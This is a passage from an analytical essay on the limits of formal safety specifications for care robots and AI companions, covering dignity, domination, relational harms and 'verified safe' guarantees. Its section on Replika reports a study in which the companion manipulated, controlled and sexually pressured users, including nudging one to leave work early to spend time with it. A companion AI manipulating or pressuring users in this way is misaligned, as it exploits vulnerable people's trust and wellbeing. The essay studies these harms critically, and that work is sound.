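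A world model can separate the neighbours from the wind by recording who moved the bottles. Other pairs are harder. A lobster restaurant ties a plastic bib round the neck of every adult who orders lobster. A care home ties the same bib, with the same knot, round the neck of a retired judge who eats his soup perfectly tidily. The diners think it's funny, while the judge may well feel that the home has made a toddler of him. The difference lies in what a bib means in each place. A robot's world model would need a variable for that meaning, and somebody would have to decide its value for bibs, nicknames, high chairs and everything else. ("Humiliating" is a thick concept, like "cruel".)

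Anderson and Pildes hold that the standard is public, so knowing what the agent intended wouldn't settle the matter. Teenagers who honk a car horn late at night may only want to call a friend, but they are still being inconsiderate to the neighbours. A visitor from another culture may not know that not shaking somebody's hand is disrespectful. A definition of intent like the ones for deception would miss both cases.

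Even if a robot has no attitudes, the hospital that runs it may express attitudes through it. *Expressive Theories of Law* (Adler 2000) questioned whether collective bodies can express attitudes at all. Anderson and Pildes reply that a group has an attitude when its members are jointly committed to acting on it. For example, a residents' association can be friendly to a neighbour whom every member dislikes.

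Anderson and Pildes also deny that an expressive harm is a causal consequence of the act. They think it comes from acting on the wrong principle, and that adding it to material harms on one scale is confused. A definition of harm based on a single utility puts both on one scale, so a good enough lunch could make up for the contempt, as the better pension did for the lie. A prohibition that ranks above such trade-offs is closer to their view.

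Such a prohibition would be about the reasons for an action. Staying away from your mother in hospital is fine if you have a contagious illness, but callous if you only want to spare yourself unpleasantness. Counterfactual queries can test a robot's reasons. If it skipped a patient's room while carrying an infection, we can ask whether it would also have skipped the room without the infection. The test works as long as the reason changes what the robot does in some situation the model includes.

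### Kant's rule as a causal model

Kant's rule that we must never treat people merely as a means, but always also as an end, is about reasons too. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) turns the rule into a definition a computer can check.

Their models have yes-or-no variables for actions, background conditions and consequences, with equations for how the consequences depend on the rest. The modeller also lists the goals of each action, the people concerned, and which actions and consequences affect each person, for better or for worse. An action treats a person $p$ *as an end* if at least one of its goals affects $p$ positively and none affects $p$ negatively. It treats $p$ *as a means* if the action, or something it brings about, affects $p$ and is a cause of one of the goals. ("Cause" here means that the goal would not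 have come about without it.) The rule permits an action if

$$\forall p\ \big(\text{Means}(p) \rightarrow \text{End}(p)\big)$$

The definition gives the right verdict on Kant's example of the false promise. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, knowing that he will never repay her, and his goal is to keep the money. The borrowing affects Alice and brings about his goal, so he treats her as a means. The goal affects her negatively, so he doesn't treat her as an end, and the rule forbids the borrowing.

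Another verdict is easier to dispute. Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so thrilled. Alice's happiness causes Celia's, but it isn't one of Bob's goals, so the rule forbids the gift even though everybody gains. Lindner and Bentzen accept this as a sign of how demanding Kant's principle is. They say that, by the same reasoning, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among his goals. One could reply that Kant objected to using people "merely" as a means, and that Bob hardly does that by delighting Alice. If the modeller adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the rule permits the same gift with the same results. The verdict on a robot's action can therefore depend on a list of goals that somebody has to write down, or has to guess if the robot learned its behaviour.

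The models also do not represent consent. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the wrong in a false promise to the deception and the victim's lack of consent. Suppose Bob instead tells Alice he will never repay her, and she gives him the money anyway. If being 100 dollars poorer still counts as a negative effect on her, the model is the same as before, and the rule forbids Bob's honest request as well as the fraud. A variable for consent would distinguish the two cases.

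The rule also permits humiliating someone in the course of helping them. Suppose a care robot washes a patient in front of visitors, and the patient is the only person in the model. The robot's goal is to get her clean, which benefits her, and it has no goal that harms her. Her exposure is only a side effect, so the robot counts as treating her as an end and is allowed to wash her. Lindner and Bentzen offer a stricter reading, under which an action treats everyone affected by its direct consequences as a means. The washing is still permitted under that reading, because the robot still treats her as an end.

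### The rule about the curtains

A group of researchers centred on the University of York writes rules for what a robot should do in particular situations, instead of defining dignity. They call these SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) explain how to turn principles into such rules. For each principle, people look for a *proxy* that a robot can act on, such as asking for assent as a proxy for autonomy, and then match it to what the robot can sense and do. For dignity in adult care, their examples include using a person's preferred title, letting her make her own tea if she has said she wants to, and leaving doors open so that she can move about. A home that left its bathroom doors open would comply with the last of these rules. They concede that a set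 of rules about privacy may not capture everything that respect for privacy involves, and they call their work a proof of concept.

A SLEEC rule consists of an event that triggers it, a response, often a deadline, and exceptions that begin with "unless". A much-used example is about a robot that helps people dress. When the user tells it to open the curtains, it should open them, "unless the user is 'undressed'". In that case it leaves them closed and tells her that "the curtains cannot be opened while you, the user, are undressed". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) includes a further exception, "unless the user is 'highly distressed' in which case the robot opens the curtains". Together these give:

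| The user who asks is | The robot |
|---|---|
| dressed | opens the curtains |
| undressed, but not highly distressed | leaves them closed and explains why |
| undressed and highly distressed | opens the curtains |

The basic rule protects the user's autonomy, and the exception for undress protects her privacy. The exception for distress presumably ranks calming her above both keeping her covered and arguing with her. The order of the exceptions matters. Earlier translations read "unless" as "or", which causes logical problems when a rule has two exceptions, so *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* replaces "unless" with "if", "else if" and "else".

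Suppose that Margaret, who is undressed, asks the robot to open the curtains while her grandson and his new girlfriend are talking in the hall. The robot leaves the curtains closed and tells her that it cannot open them while she is undressed. Because she is hard of hearing, it says this loudly enough for the couple to hear. It has obeyed the rule and humiliated her in front of her family. If her room were instead on the twelfth floor, facing the open sea, a robot that opened the curtains while she was undressed would break the rule, but she would have her view and nobody would see her.

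Both cases are omissions, which a designer can address by adding variables for who can hear and who can see in, and by writing more exceptions. But further cases will turn up, and Townsend and colleagues don't expect the list to end. They quote the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could formulate fully qualified rules of this kind.

### What the tools verify

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of check. In the first, software examines the rules themselves for conflicts, redundancies, undesirable behaviour they fail to prevent, and useful behaviour they block.

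One rule required a home robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but forbade the call if the person did not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot could never have called for help for them. The analysis exposed this problem, and the revised exception applies only to responsive people.

The second kind of check compares a formal model of the robot with the rules. In an example design, the robot delayed responding to a fall because it was fetching ingredients for a meal, and the tool produced a trace in which the call came too late.

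These checks can show that the rules make sense together and that the robot, as modelled, obeys them, but not that obeying them respects Margaret's dignity. The search for undesirable behaviour covers only concerns that somebody has listed in terms of events and conditions the robot can register. The list can include "curtains open while the user is undressed", but it can't include "Margaret humiliated" until somebody specifies how the robot would detect that.

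Rules of this form also do not rule out treating people as unequals, because each rule applies to one run at a time. Another rule gives the same robot ten minutes to tell its user that it is time to eat. In a care home, the robot could tell the white residents at once and the black residents after nine minutes, every day, without breaking the rule. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) predicts that work on ethical and social requirements will help identify whole classes of properties that existing specification languages cannot express, but HyperLTL can compare runs, so it could express a rule against this pattern.

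### Demeaning pictures of a group

A system can also demean people who never use it. Researchers use the term *representational harm* for a system's demeaning portrayal of a social group. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023), which measures this harm in language models, defines it as the systematic association of marginalised groups with negative perception and stereotypes.

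A probabilistic program can state part of this harm. Suppose 30% of welfare recipients belong to some minority, but an image generator asked for pictures of welfare recipients shows members of that minority 90% of the time. A limit on the probability of showing a member of the minority, given that request, rules this out.

A single racist cartoon has no frequency, however, and whether it is an insult can depend on the context. A museum's guide may show it to visitors in an exhibition about propaganda, while a housing office's chatbot may show the identical image to an applicant from the group it mocks. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) takes its framework from the study of what people do by speaking, such as promising, warning or insulting, and separates what a representational harm is from how to measure it. On that approach, one could say that showing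 the cartoon to the applicant is an insult and showing it to the museum's visitors isn't.

The harm may not show in what people do after they see the cartoon. Suppose an experimenter shows it to half of a group of landlords, and both halves then accept the same share of applicants from the minority. The measured effect would be zero whether the landlords found the cartoon repellent or had all believed the stereotype beforehand. The experiment also leaves out the applicants, who may feel degraded but still fill in the form as they would have done anyway, because they need a flat. Variables for what people think and feel would cover some of this, but for Anderson and Pildes they would not cover all of it, since the contempt lies in the principle that the housing office acts on.

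A designer can forbid an act without proving that it does damage, so a specification doesn't have to settle whether an insult without any effects harms anyone. People who think that only effects matter may doubt that it does. According to Anderson and Pildes, the US Supreme Court has similarly struck down laws for the contempt or hostility they expressed, without requiring evidence of bad consequences. It is easy to write a rule against showing applicants a particular insulting cartoon, but much harder to write one that also covers new cartoons, which may rely on jokes that nobody has made yet.

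### Rules written with the people affected

A good care worker may think a definition of dignity is unnecessary, since she treats residents decently without one. Perhaps a robot can too, as long as the people it looks after help write its rules. Their involvement would help because residents and carers know about problems, such as an open bathroom door, that an engineer may not. They can also change a rule that turns out badly. Asking people how they want to be treated also shows them respect, which no definition would do.

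The researchers have taken only first steps in this direction. Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, advocacy groups, lawyers and members of the public to take part, and accept that these groups may disagree. The developers of the fall-monitoring robot chose its tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a preliminary study in which eight stakeholders helped assess a tool for writing and checking rules. Evidence that the rules make people feel better treated would have to come from a study of the robot in use.

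Taking part also helps some people more than others. Somebody who has lived for years in a home where the staff wash people with the door open may not think to ask for it to be closed. People with advanced dementia may be unable to take part at all, although they are among those who most need help with dressing. Killmister argues that violating somebody's dignity means preventing her from upholding standards that she or her community holds. To apply this account, a modeller can record that a woman has always covered her hair, and the robot can go on covering it when she can no longer ask. If she has stopped expecting anything for herself, the modeller may still be able to use her community's standards.

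For a robot with one job in one flat, local rules seem good enough, and better than waiting for a theory of dignity. The guarantee should then cover only what the verifier proved, which is that the curtains stay closed while the user is undressed, with the listed exceptions. A general-purpose assistant will meet people in situations that no group of residents has discussed, and local rules will protect them much less.

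SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules specify how a system responds to particular conditions and don't determine its overall objectives, according to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026). A care company might buy dressing robots so that it can dismiss the carers who used to chat with people while helping them dress. The robots could follow every rule about curtains, titles and tea while some of their users spoke to no other person before lunch. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates such rules into logic for robots, says an ethical review of the entire system is still essential.

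## Harms in relationships and in the balance of power

A *relational harm* is a wrong in how parties stand to each other. A landlord who can evict a tenant on a whim *dominates* her. A man who can't get through an evening without a chatbot *depends* on it. A friend who passes on a secret *betrays* the person who confided it. Robots that dress people *displace* human ties when they replace carers, because the people they dress lose a relationship, even though nobody injures or insults them.

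Philosophers have worked out domination in the most detail, and computer scientists have a logic that comes close to expressing it.

### A master who never interferes

The Romans used *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on the will of a master, however much freedom the master allowed. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends a modern version of the idea. An agent interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a person in a choice if the agent can interfere in it more or less at will. Suppose an employer could fire a woman for talking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks freely only because he allows it, so he dominates her in that choice.

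The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference. Republican philosophers deny that this makes him freer, as it would if freedom were the absence of interference. They want to make the master "less of a master", and making him kinder doesn't do that.

Pettit doesn't treat every such power as a serious wrong. He is concerned with power over a person's basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing her own affairs. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference.

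He contrasts domination with what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination. Subordination requires the parties to register the inequality in some way, for instance because the stronger one uses the power or the weaker one submits to it. It also holds only between natural persons, so neither a company nor an AI system could subordinate anyone. Domination, however, can exist without the victim's knowledge. A system that could lock a man in his flat may dominate him even if he doesn't know it has that power.

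### Two guardians with the same policy

Frank is 84 and lives alone with an AI guardian that watches for falls. In one version, his front door has a motor that lets the guardian lock him in. In the other, it has no motor, so the guardian can only watch. The guardian follows the same policy in both versions, which is to leave the door alone.

A small model has two states, *open* and *shut*, and the door starts open. At each step the guardian can *wait* or *lock* with the motor, but can only *wait* without it. If the policy is fixed so that the guardian always waits, the models with and without the motor produce the same single trace, in which the door stays open forever. No trace property, hyperproperty or bound on a probability can then distinguish them. Computation tree logic can't either, because fixing the policy removes every branch on which the door locks from the tree of possible continuations.

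Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005), in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning*, explain why the power vanishes. When an agent irrevocably commits to a strategy, their formalism deletes every transition in which the agent acts differently. In their example, an agent can choose to die or to stay alive at the next step. Once it commits to either, the statement that it has a free choice becomes false. Fixing the guardian's policy likewise deletes its ability to lock the door, even though the motor is still there.

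Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can state the power if we apply it before fixing the policy. Its main operator, $\langle\!\langle C\rangle\!\rangle\varphi$, means that the agents in the group $C$ have strategies that make $\varphi$ true whatever everyone else does. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) describes this as the "power to enforce" $\varphi$. If $g$ is the guardian, its power over the door is

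$$D = \langle\!\langle g\rangle\!\rangle\mathbf{X}\,\text{shut}\ \wedge\ \langle\!\langle g\rangle\!\rangle\mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{shut}$$

The formula needs both halves because the guardian must be able to use the power *at will*. If a timer shut the door at ten every night whatever the guardian did, the guardian would not control the door.

| | Door with a motor | Door without a motor |
|---|---|---|
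| $D$, before the policy is fixed | true | false |
| $D$, after the policy is fixed | false | false |
| "The door is always open", after the policy is fixed | true | true |

A specification can therefore require $\mathbf{AG}\,\neg D$, meaning that the guardian never has this power in any reachable state of the model. Algorithms can check such formulas in time polynomial in the size of the model.

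The guaranteed-safe design can express this rule because $\psi(\pi,m)$ also depends on the world model, and only one of the two models contains a way to lock the door. The two travel assistants that told Carla about the plane crash were a harder case because they shared both a policy and a world. The specification fails to distinguish the guardians only if the designer evaluates it on traces alone.

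A designer could also add a predicate for "the door has a motor", and linear temporal logic would then separate the two cases. But the guardian might keep Frank at home in other ways, such as by freezing his bank card or cancelling his taxis. The designer would have to think of each method and add a predicate for it, whereas an ATL formula such as $\langle\!\langle g\rangle\!\rangle\mathbf{F}\,\text{housebound}$ covers any method the model contains, including combinations of actions nobody had thought of.

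ATL can also express the requirement that a user be able to delete her account whatever the company does, which the earlier rule, $\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\,d$, left out. The formula is $\mathbf{AG}\,\langle\!\langle u\rangle\!\rangle\mathbf{F}\,d$, where $u$ is the user.

ATL doesn't match Pettit's definition exactly, because Pettit thinks an agent can dominate only if it knows about its power. In ATL, the guardian has the power if a suitable strategy exists, even if locking the door takes a maintenance command that the guardian has no way to discover.

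### Whom the power answers to

In an example of Pettit's that the encyclopedia retells, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can keep the cupboard locked tonight whatever Andrea does. A man who had stolen her keys could do the same, and the same ATL formula would describe both men's power. But Pettit holds that Bob doesn't dominate Andrea, because he answers to her for how he uses the keys.

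Republican political theorists disagree about what makes a power answerable. On a procedural view, effective rules, known to everyone concerned, must reliably control it. On a democratic view, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly.

ATL seems able to state the democratic view for this example as $\langle\!\langle a\rangle\!\rangle\mathbf{F}\,\text{keys}$, since Andrea can get her keys back by giving notice. Whether the formula is true depends on how the modeller describes Bob. If the model includes everything Bob is physically able to do, he can ignore the notice, so Andrea has no strategy that guarantees she gets her keys back, and the formula doesn't distinguish Bob from the thief. If the modeller rules out Bob breaking his word, the formula is true, but only because the modeller has already assumed that he answers to her.

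List's formal analysis in *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law* also depends on which possibilities are included. He requires republican freedom to hold across a range of possible worlds, while non-interference need only hold in the actual one. Institutions can change that range. If police begin to patrol a street and catch every thief immediately, worlds in which theft succeeds there are no longer socially possible. List expressly does not address when interference is arbitrary, and that part of the definition distinguishes Bob from the thief.

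A power may also be unanswerable because the person who could check it never does. Suppose a nurse can override the lock from her office and let Frank out. Under the ATL formula, the guardian then lacks the power to keep the door shut. But if the nurse never looks at the screen, we can treat her as committed to doing nothing, and the guardian has the power again. (Van der Hoek and colleagues have a similar case, in which two agents can send a cargo to Paris only if a third commits to staying idle.) *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal right to override a system is not enough without the practical capacity to use it. Independent central banks are tolerable partly because legislators can change their mandates and occasionally do. When a system is far more capable than its overseers, the gap in ability is itself the source of domination, and redesigning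 the institution may not remove it.

According to *Digital Domination* (2025), Pettit's 1996 definition of domination required a capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will", so the penalties for interfering matter too. Standard ATL does not distinguish a guardian whose owner would face ruin for locking the door from one whose owner would face no penalty. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) extends the logic to express that a group has a single strategy that both achieves its aim and keeps its long-run average payoff above a threshold. Checking such formulas for a single payoff is no harder, in the worst case, than checking formulas of ATL\*, the version of ATL that allows any linear temporal formula as an aim.

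An average over an infinite future is a strange measure of impunity, though. Suppose the company earns £100 a day and would pay a single fine of £1 million for locking Frank in. After $n$ days its daily average is $100 - 1{,}000{,}000/n$, which approaches £100 as $n$ grows, so by this measure the fine costs nothing. A fine charged for every day the door stayed shut would lower the average.

Even a complete account of strategies and costs would not show whether anyone was entitled to the power. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that good ends alone cannot answer the objections to one person exercising power over another. The power must also be legitimate, and the right people must hold it. A modeller can add a predicate for "authorised" and list who has signed what, but the signatures don't settle whether the arrangement is legitimate.

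### Whether a proof ends the domination

If the verifier proves that the guardian with the motor will never lock the door, some philosophers would say that Frank has everything he could reasonably want. They suspect that non-domination is just an obscure name for security against interference. The encyclopedia traces this objection to William Paley in 1785. Republicans reply that someone with an exceptionally kind master is also fairly secure against interference but still has a master.

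A proof is better than kindness in one respect, because a kind master can change his mind. If nobody could alter the guardian's policy, it would be hard to say that Frank depended on anyone's goodwill, and the motor would threaten him about as much as a wall does. Removing the motor would achieve the same result with much less to verify. But some homes need a motor, because a resident with dementia may walk out into traffic at night.

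In practice, somebody can alter the policy. The company that runs the guardian might issue a new specification tomorrow under which the door locks at dusk, and the verifier would then prove that the guardian complies. If we include the company in the model as an agent $c$, its power is

$$\langle\!\langle c\rangle\!\rangle\mathbf{F}\,\text{shut}\ \wedge\ \langle\!\langle c\rangle\!\rangle\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{shut}$$

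and this can be true while the proof about the present guardian is perfectly sound. The proof may even increase the company's power, since a guardian that provably follows its specification is a more reliable tool for whoever writes the specification.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republican theorists tend to hold that only agents can dominate, where an agent is something that can act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. If the guardian isn't an agent, the company was the one dominating Frank all along, and the proof didn't change that. If the guardian is an agent, the proof rules it out as a possible dominator but doesn't rule out the company.

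A designer can require Frank's agreement before any update to the door's rules takes effect, and check that the company has no strategy for getting around this requirement. The world model must then include the company and the update mechanism, which a model of Frank's flat would normally leave out.

Another response is to give control of the specification to all the residents of Frank's building. This raises the old problem of who guards people against their guardian. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, acknowledges that a state strong enough to protect its citizens is probably strong enough to dominate them, so the citizens must control it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, objects that a people with the power to resist the government also has the power to dominate any individual. Frank's neighbours could vote to lock him in.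 Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that republican freedom defeats itself in this way.

ATL would support Simpson's position too easily. In ATL, a group has a power whenever suitable strategies exist, even if its members have never met and have no way to agree on a plan. By that standard, any few strangers strong enough to hold Frank's door shut have power over him. Somebody has to decide which groups are organised enough to count. Pettit's eyeball test offers some guidance, because Frank has no good reason to fear a random set of passers-by, but ATL does not define "good reason".

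### Thirteen harmful behaviours of a companion

A company can gain power over people who depend on its product, even if they are free to leave. For example, a company that runs a companion system can change or withdraw something its users may love. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) warns that dependence on AI systems makes people vulnerable to domination, which it defines as having enough power over someone's information or circumstances that they choose whatever the dominator wants, regardless of their own values.

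In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied Replika, a companion app with over 10 million users. They collected six years of posts, up to March 2023, from the largest online forum for its users and extracted the text from screenshots of conversations, which gave them 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 people. Two researchers coded a random sample of 2,000 excerpts by hand and found harmful behaviour in 454. GPT-4o's codes for the same sample agreed moderately well with theirs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and it then coded the rest.

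Zhang and colleagues identified 10,371 excerpts and posts with harmful behaviour, or 29.3%. The rate in the hand-coded sample was 22.7%, so the model may have flagged too many. Neither figure measures how often Replika behaves harmfully, because users chose which conversations to post.

The researchers took their first list of harms from existing taxonomies of AI harm. It did not cover manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity in these conversations, so they added categories from research on relationships between people. The final list has 13 behaviours, which can be sorted roughly by how much an observer would need to know to recognise the harm.

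| What an observer needs to know | Behaviours | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| One message or a short exchange | Sexual misconduct, physical aggression, antisocial behaviour, misinformation, verbal abuse, biased opinion, encouraging substance abuse, encouraging self-harm, privacy violations | 7,638 |
| A long history | Control, manipulation | 1,004 |
| What the relationship means to the user | Disregard, infidelity | 1,672 |

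The behaviours in the first row suit temporal logic fairly well. Many users complained that Replika kept making sexual advances after they had told it to stop. A rule against this is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{stop} \rightarrow (\neg\text{advance}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{invited})\big)$$

which forbids any advance after a refusal until the user invites one. Something still has to recognise an advance, but it needs only the current conversation to do so.

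Control and manipulation sometimes show in a single message too, but often one message matters little by itself. One user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika answered yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. A friend might say this as a joke. If the companion says it every afternoon and the user keeps following the advice, he may lose his job. A companion's request for a virtual necklace is a minor nuisance if it happens once, but may be exploiting a lonely person if it happens every week.

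Whether a chatbot's message counts as infidelity depends on what the user takes the relationship to be. In one conversation, Replika announced that it had a crush on someone. A user who regards Replika as her partner may feel betrayed by this, and one wrote that her Replika had cheated on her and liked it. Someone using the app to write a soap opera might welcome the same message as a plot twist. If the world model contains only the messages, the two conversations are the same trace. Replika sells relationship tiers, so a designer could forbid such announcements to anyone on a romantic tier. But the tier is an unreliable sign of how a user sees the relationship, because someone may buy it out of curiosity and someone in love may never pay for it.

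Disregard is similar. When a user said he wanted to talk about his feelings, Replika replied that it would rather not. A bank's chatbot could reasonably say the same. Zhang and colleagues class the reply as a transgression because Replika presents itself as an empathetic listener, so the refusal breaks an implicit rule of the relationship.

The 13 behaviours include neither emotional dependence nor the loss of human friends. Zhang and colleagues mention dependence as a known concern, but their excerpts typically contain only a few exchanges, too few to show a friendship fading.

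The company can also change every user's relationship at once. After the complaints about unwanted advances, it abruptly shut down erotic roleplay in early 2023, then restored it for selected users a month later. The shutdown may well have protected people, but the company still decided what thousands of users' AI partners would do.

A relationship can also change what a person wants. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) points out that traditional alignment research assumes that human goals are stable, defined in advance and independent of the interaction. It proposes *socioaffective alignment*, which means aligning a system with people's goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and psychological life influence each other. Suppose a woman no longer wants to see her friends after a year with an AI companion. She is content by her present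 goals but isolated by her earlier ones. The proposal draws attention to such changes, but a modeller still has to decide which of her preferences count, as with the definitions of harm.

### Small steps that add up

The woman could lose her friends without the companion doing anything wrong on any one evening. Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, argues that the worst harms from AI systems in institutions usually arise this way, through repeated steps that are each acceptable.

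In one of his examples, a public agency gives its caseworkers a risk score for each case. They may override it, but accepting it is quicker. Supervisors write the score into their templates. Because the system seems reliable, the agency moves staff away from reviewing decisions and later retrains the model on records that the scores have influenced. People can still formally appeal, but eventually nobody has the time or the evidence to overturn a decision.

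Basir models this with a *Petri net*. A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that add or remove them. A *marking* gives the number of tokens in each place. Some markings are forbidden, and the system counts as responsible only if no sequence of transitions can reach one:

$$\text{Reach}(\mathcal{N}, M_0) \cap \mathcal{M}_{\text{bad}} = \emptyset$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the net, $M_0$ its initial marking and $\mathcal{M}_{\text{bad}}$ the set of forbidden markings. Suppose the agency's reliance on the score starts at 2 tokens and its capacity for review at 6, and the rule forbids reliance from exceeding capacity. Each new template adds a token of reliance, and each staff cut removes a token of capacity. After two templates and two cuts, both are at 4. A third template then breaks the rule, although it adds only one token, just as the first did.

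A rule about single steps can't detect this, so either the formula or the model has to count. Suppose a designer wants a companion's user to spend at most 20 of any 30 consecutive evenings at home with it. Linear temporal logic can state this rule because the number of evenings is fixed, but a formula that simply lists every way of choosing 21 evenings out of 30 has over 14 million combinations. No formula of the logic can state the rule that the user must never have stayed in more often than she has gone out since she installed the app, because there is no limit to how high it might have to count. Adding a running quantity $x$ to the model solves both problems. For the second rule, $x$ starts at 0, rises by one when she stays in and falls by one when she goes out, and the rule becomes $\mathbf{G}(x \le 0)$.

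Basir prefers Petri nets because their tokens make such quantities explicit, but he admits that one can add memory to the states of other models. A probabilistic program or an ordinary transition system would work equally well here, as long as the modeler includes a counter.

The rule about evenings also has the problem that arose with the gambler. The user may want to stay in, and if the rule must hold whatever she chooses, the companion would have to refuse to talk to her. A designer could instead count only the evenings on which the companion encouraged her to stay in. That limits the companion's encouragement and leaves her free to stay in, but it doesn't cover a companion that keeps her in simply by being more agreeable than her friends.

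Basir also makes the stronger claim that a system that runs for long enough will eventually find a path to any reachable forbidden state. He only sketches the argument, and it needs an extra assumption about the probabilities. For example, if the chance of entering the state is one in four at the first step and halves at every step after that, the total chance never exceeds one half. A verifier that knows the policy may also be able to prove that the system never takes the path, as with Frank's guardian.

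The net also doesn't record who decides whether a transition occurs. In Basir's scheme, governance is the "legitimate modification" of the net, which includes redefining the forbidden markings. Whoever modifies the net is in the same position as the company that can update Frank's guardian, but the net has no variable for whether the modification is legitimate.

A care company using the dressing robots could count the days since each resident last talked to another person and require that the count never reach two. This would have exposed the effect of dismissing the carers. But a brief exchange with a delivery driver would reset the count just as a daughter's afternoon visit would.

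## How choosing a language leaves harms out of a safety guarantee

A harm can drop out of a guarantee without anybody deciding to leave it out. Suppose a hospital buys a robot that takes medicines round a ward at night. The world model has variables for where the robot and the people are and for the dose each patient receives. The designers write the specification in linear temporal logic (LTL):

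$$\mathbf{G}(\text{dose} \le \text{limit})\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{collision}$$

One patient, Grace, takes a drug for HIV. To check that it has the right bed, the robot reads out her name and the name of the drug, and the woman in the next bed hears both. The guarantee misses this harm in four steps:

1. The world model fixes the variables. It has none for what the robot says or who can hear it.
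2. The language fixes how the variables can combine. With a variable for speech, LTL could forbid the robot to name a drug within earshot of others. It still couldn't require that nobody be able to work out Grace's drug from the robot's behaviour, because that rule compares traces.
3. The designers pick some of the sentences that the language allows. They picked two.
4. The verifier proves those two sentences. The missing one doesn't make any step of the proof fail.

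The hospital then puts up a notice saying that the robot is "verified safe", although the verifier has proved something only about doses and collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that they use "safety" for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, which is broader than its technical sense in formal methods. A patient reading the notice will probably take the word more broadly still, to mean that the robot won't hurt her in any way she would mind.

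The paper recommends a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is inaccurate and hands over to a backup system if it finds any. This monitor would raise the alarm if the robot went to the wrong bed, but not when the robot reads out Grace's drug, because every prediction the model makes about positions and doses still comes true.

### Forbidden, permitted and never mentioned

A specification sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable, but the designers' thinking about harms doesn't divide so neatly. They forbade overdoses. They discussed whether the robot should be allowed to wake people and permitted it, because some medicines are due at three in the morning. They never considered that the robot might read out the names of drugs.

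Let $\llbracket\varphi\rrbracket$ be the set of traces that satisfy the specification $\varphi$. The verifier shows that

$$\text{Traces}(\text{robot}) \subseteq \llbracket\varphi\rrbracket$$

and $\llbracket\varphi\rrbracket$ leaves room both for nights when the robot wakes people and for nights when it gives away Grace's diagnosis. The designers might want the certificate to record their decision about noise. They could add a variable $w$ for "the robot wakes somebody" and a clause saying that this may or may not happen, $\mathbf{G}(w \vee \neg w)$. But this clause is true of every trace, so exactly the same robots pass with it as without it. Permitting a harm in LTL comes to the same thing as not forbidding it, and a certificate therefore looks the same whether the designers accepted a harm or overlooked it.

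A bound on a probability does show that someone made a decision. If the specification allows the robot to wake at most one patient in ten, readers can see that someone considered the harm and chose a figure. Logics with an operator for permission can also record the decision. A simpler method is to attach a plain-English list of the harms that the designers considered and accepted. Patients could then dispute the decision about noise, but Grace's complaint would still be missing from both the formula and the list.

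### Eight sketches

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate their design with eight sketches. These show what experts think of writing down first, but each is only a few lines long, so a gap in one doesn't show that a finished system would have the same gap.

| Sketch | What the specification covers | What it leaves undefined | A harm it doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | The new program does what the old one did, without certain kinds of security flaw | Which parts of the program's state are "relevant" | Whatever the old program did to people |
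| Self-driving car | Ranked rules | The content of the rules | Refusing to pick people up in poor districts |
| Household robot | Chores, safe movement and adapting to a person's needs | "Harm" | Exposing someone to visitors |
| Medical diagnosis | Precise diagnosis, causes and effective treatment | "Effective" | Pressing a treatment on someone who has refused it |
| Data centre | Efficient allocation, legal compliance and security | "Efficient" | Making a hospital wait behind a richer customer |
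| Replacing old software | The old code's intended function, without bugs | "Intended" | Treating people badly on purpose |
| DNA synthesis | Rejecting sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins, and accepting useful ones | "Could be used" | Copying somebody's genes without her knowledge |
| Stabilising the climate | A stable climate and a healthy ecosystem | "Health" | Moving the rain away from one country's farms |

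Only one of the eight specifications, the household robot's, contains the word "harm". None mentions consent, deception, privacy or dignity. Elsewhere in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring an AI system to be truthful or to explain its actions, but none of the eight specifications includes such a requirement.

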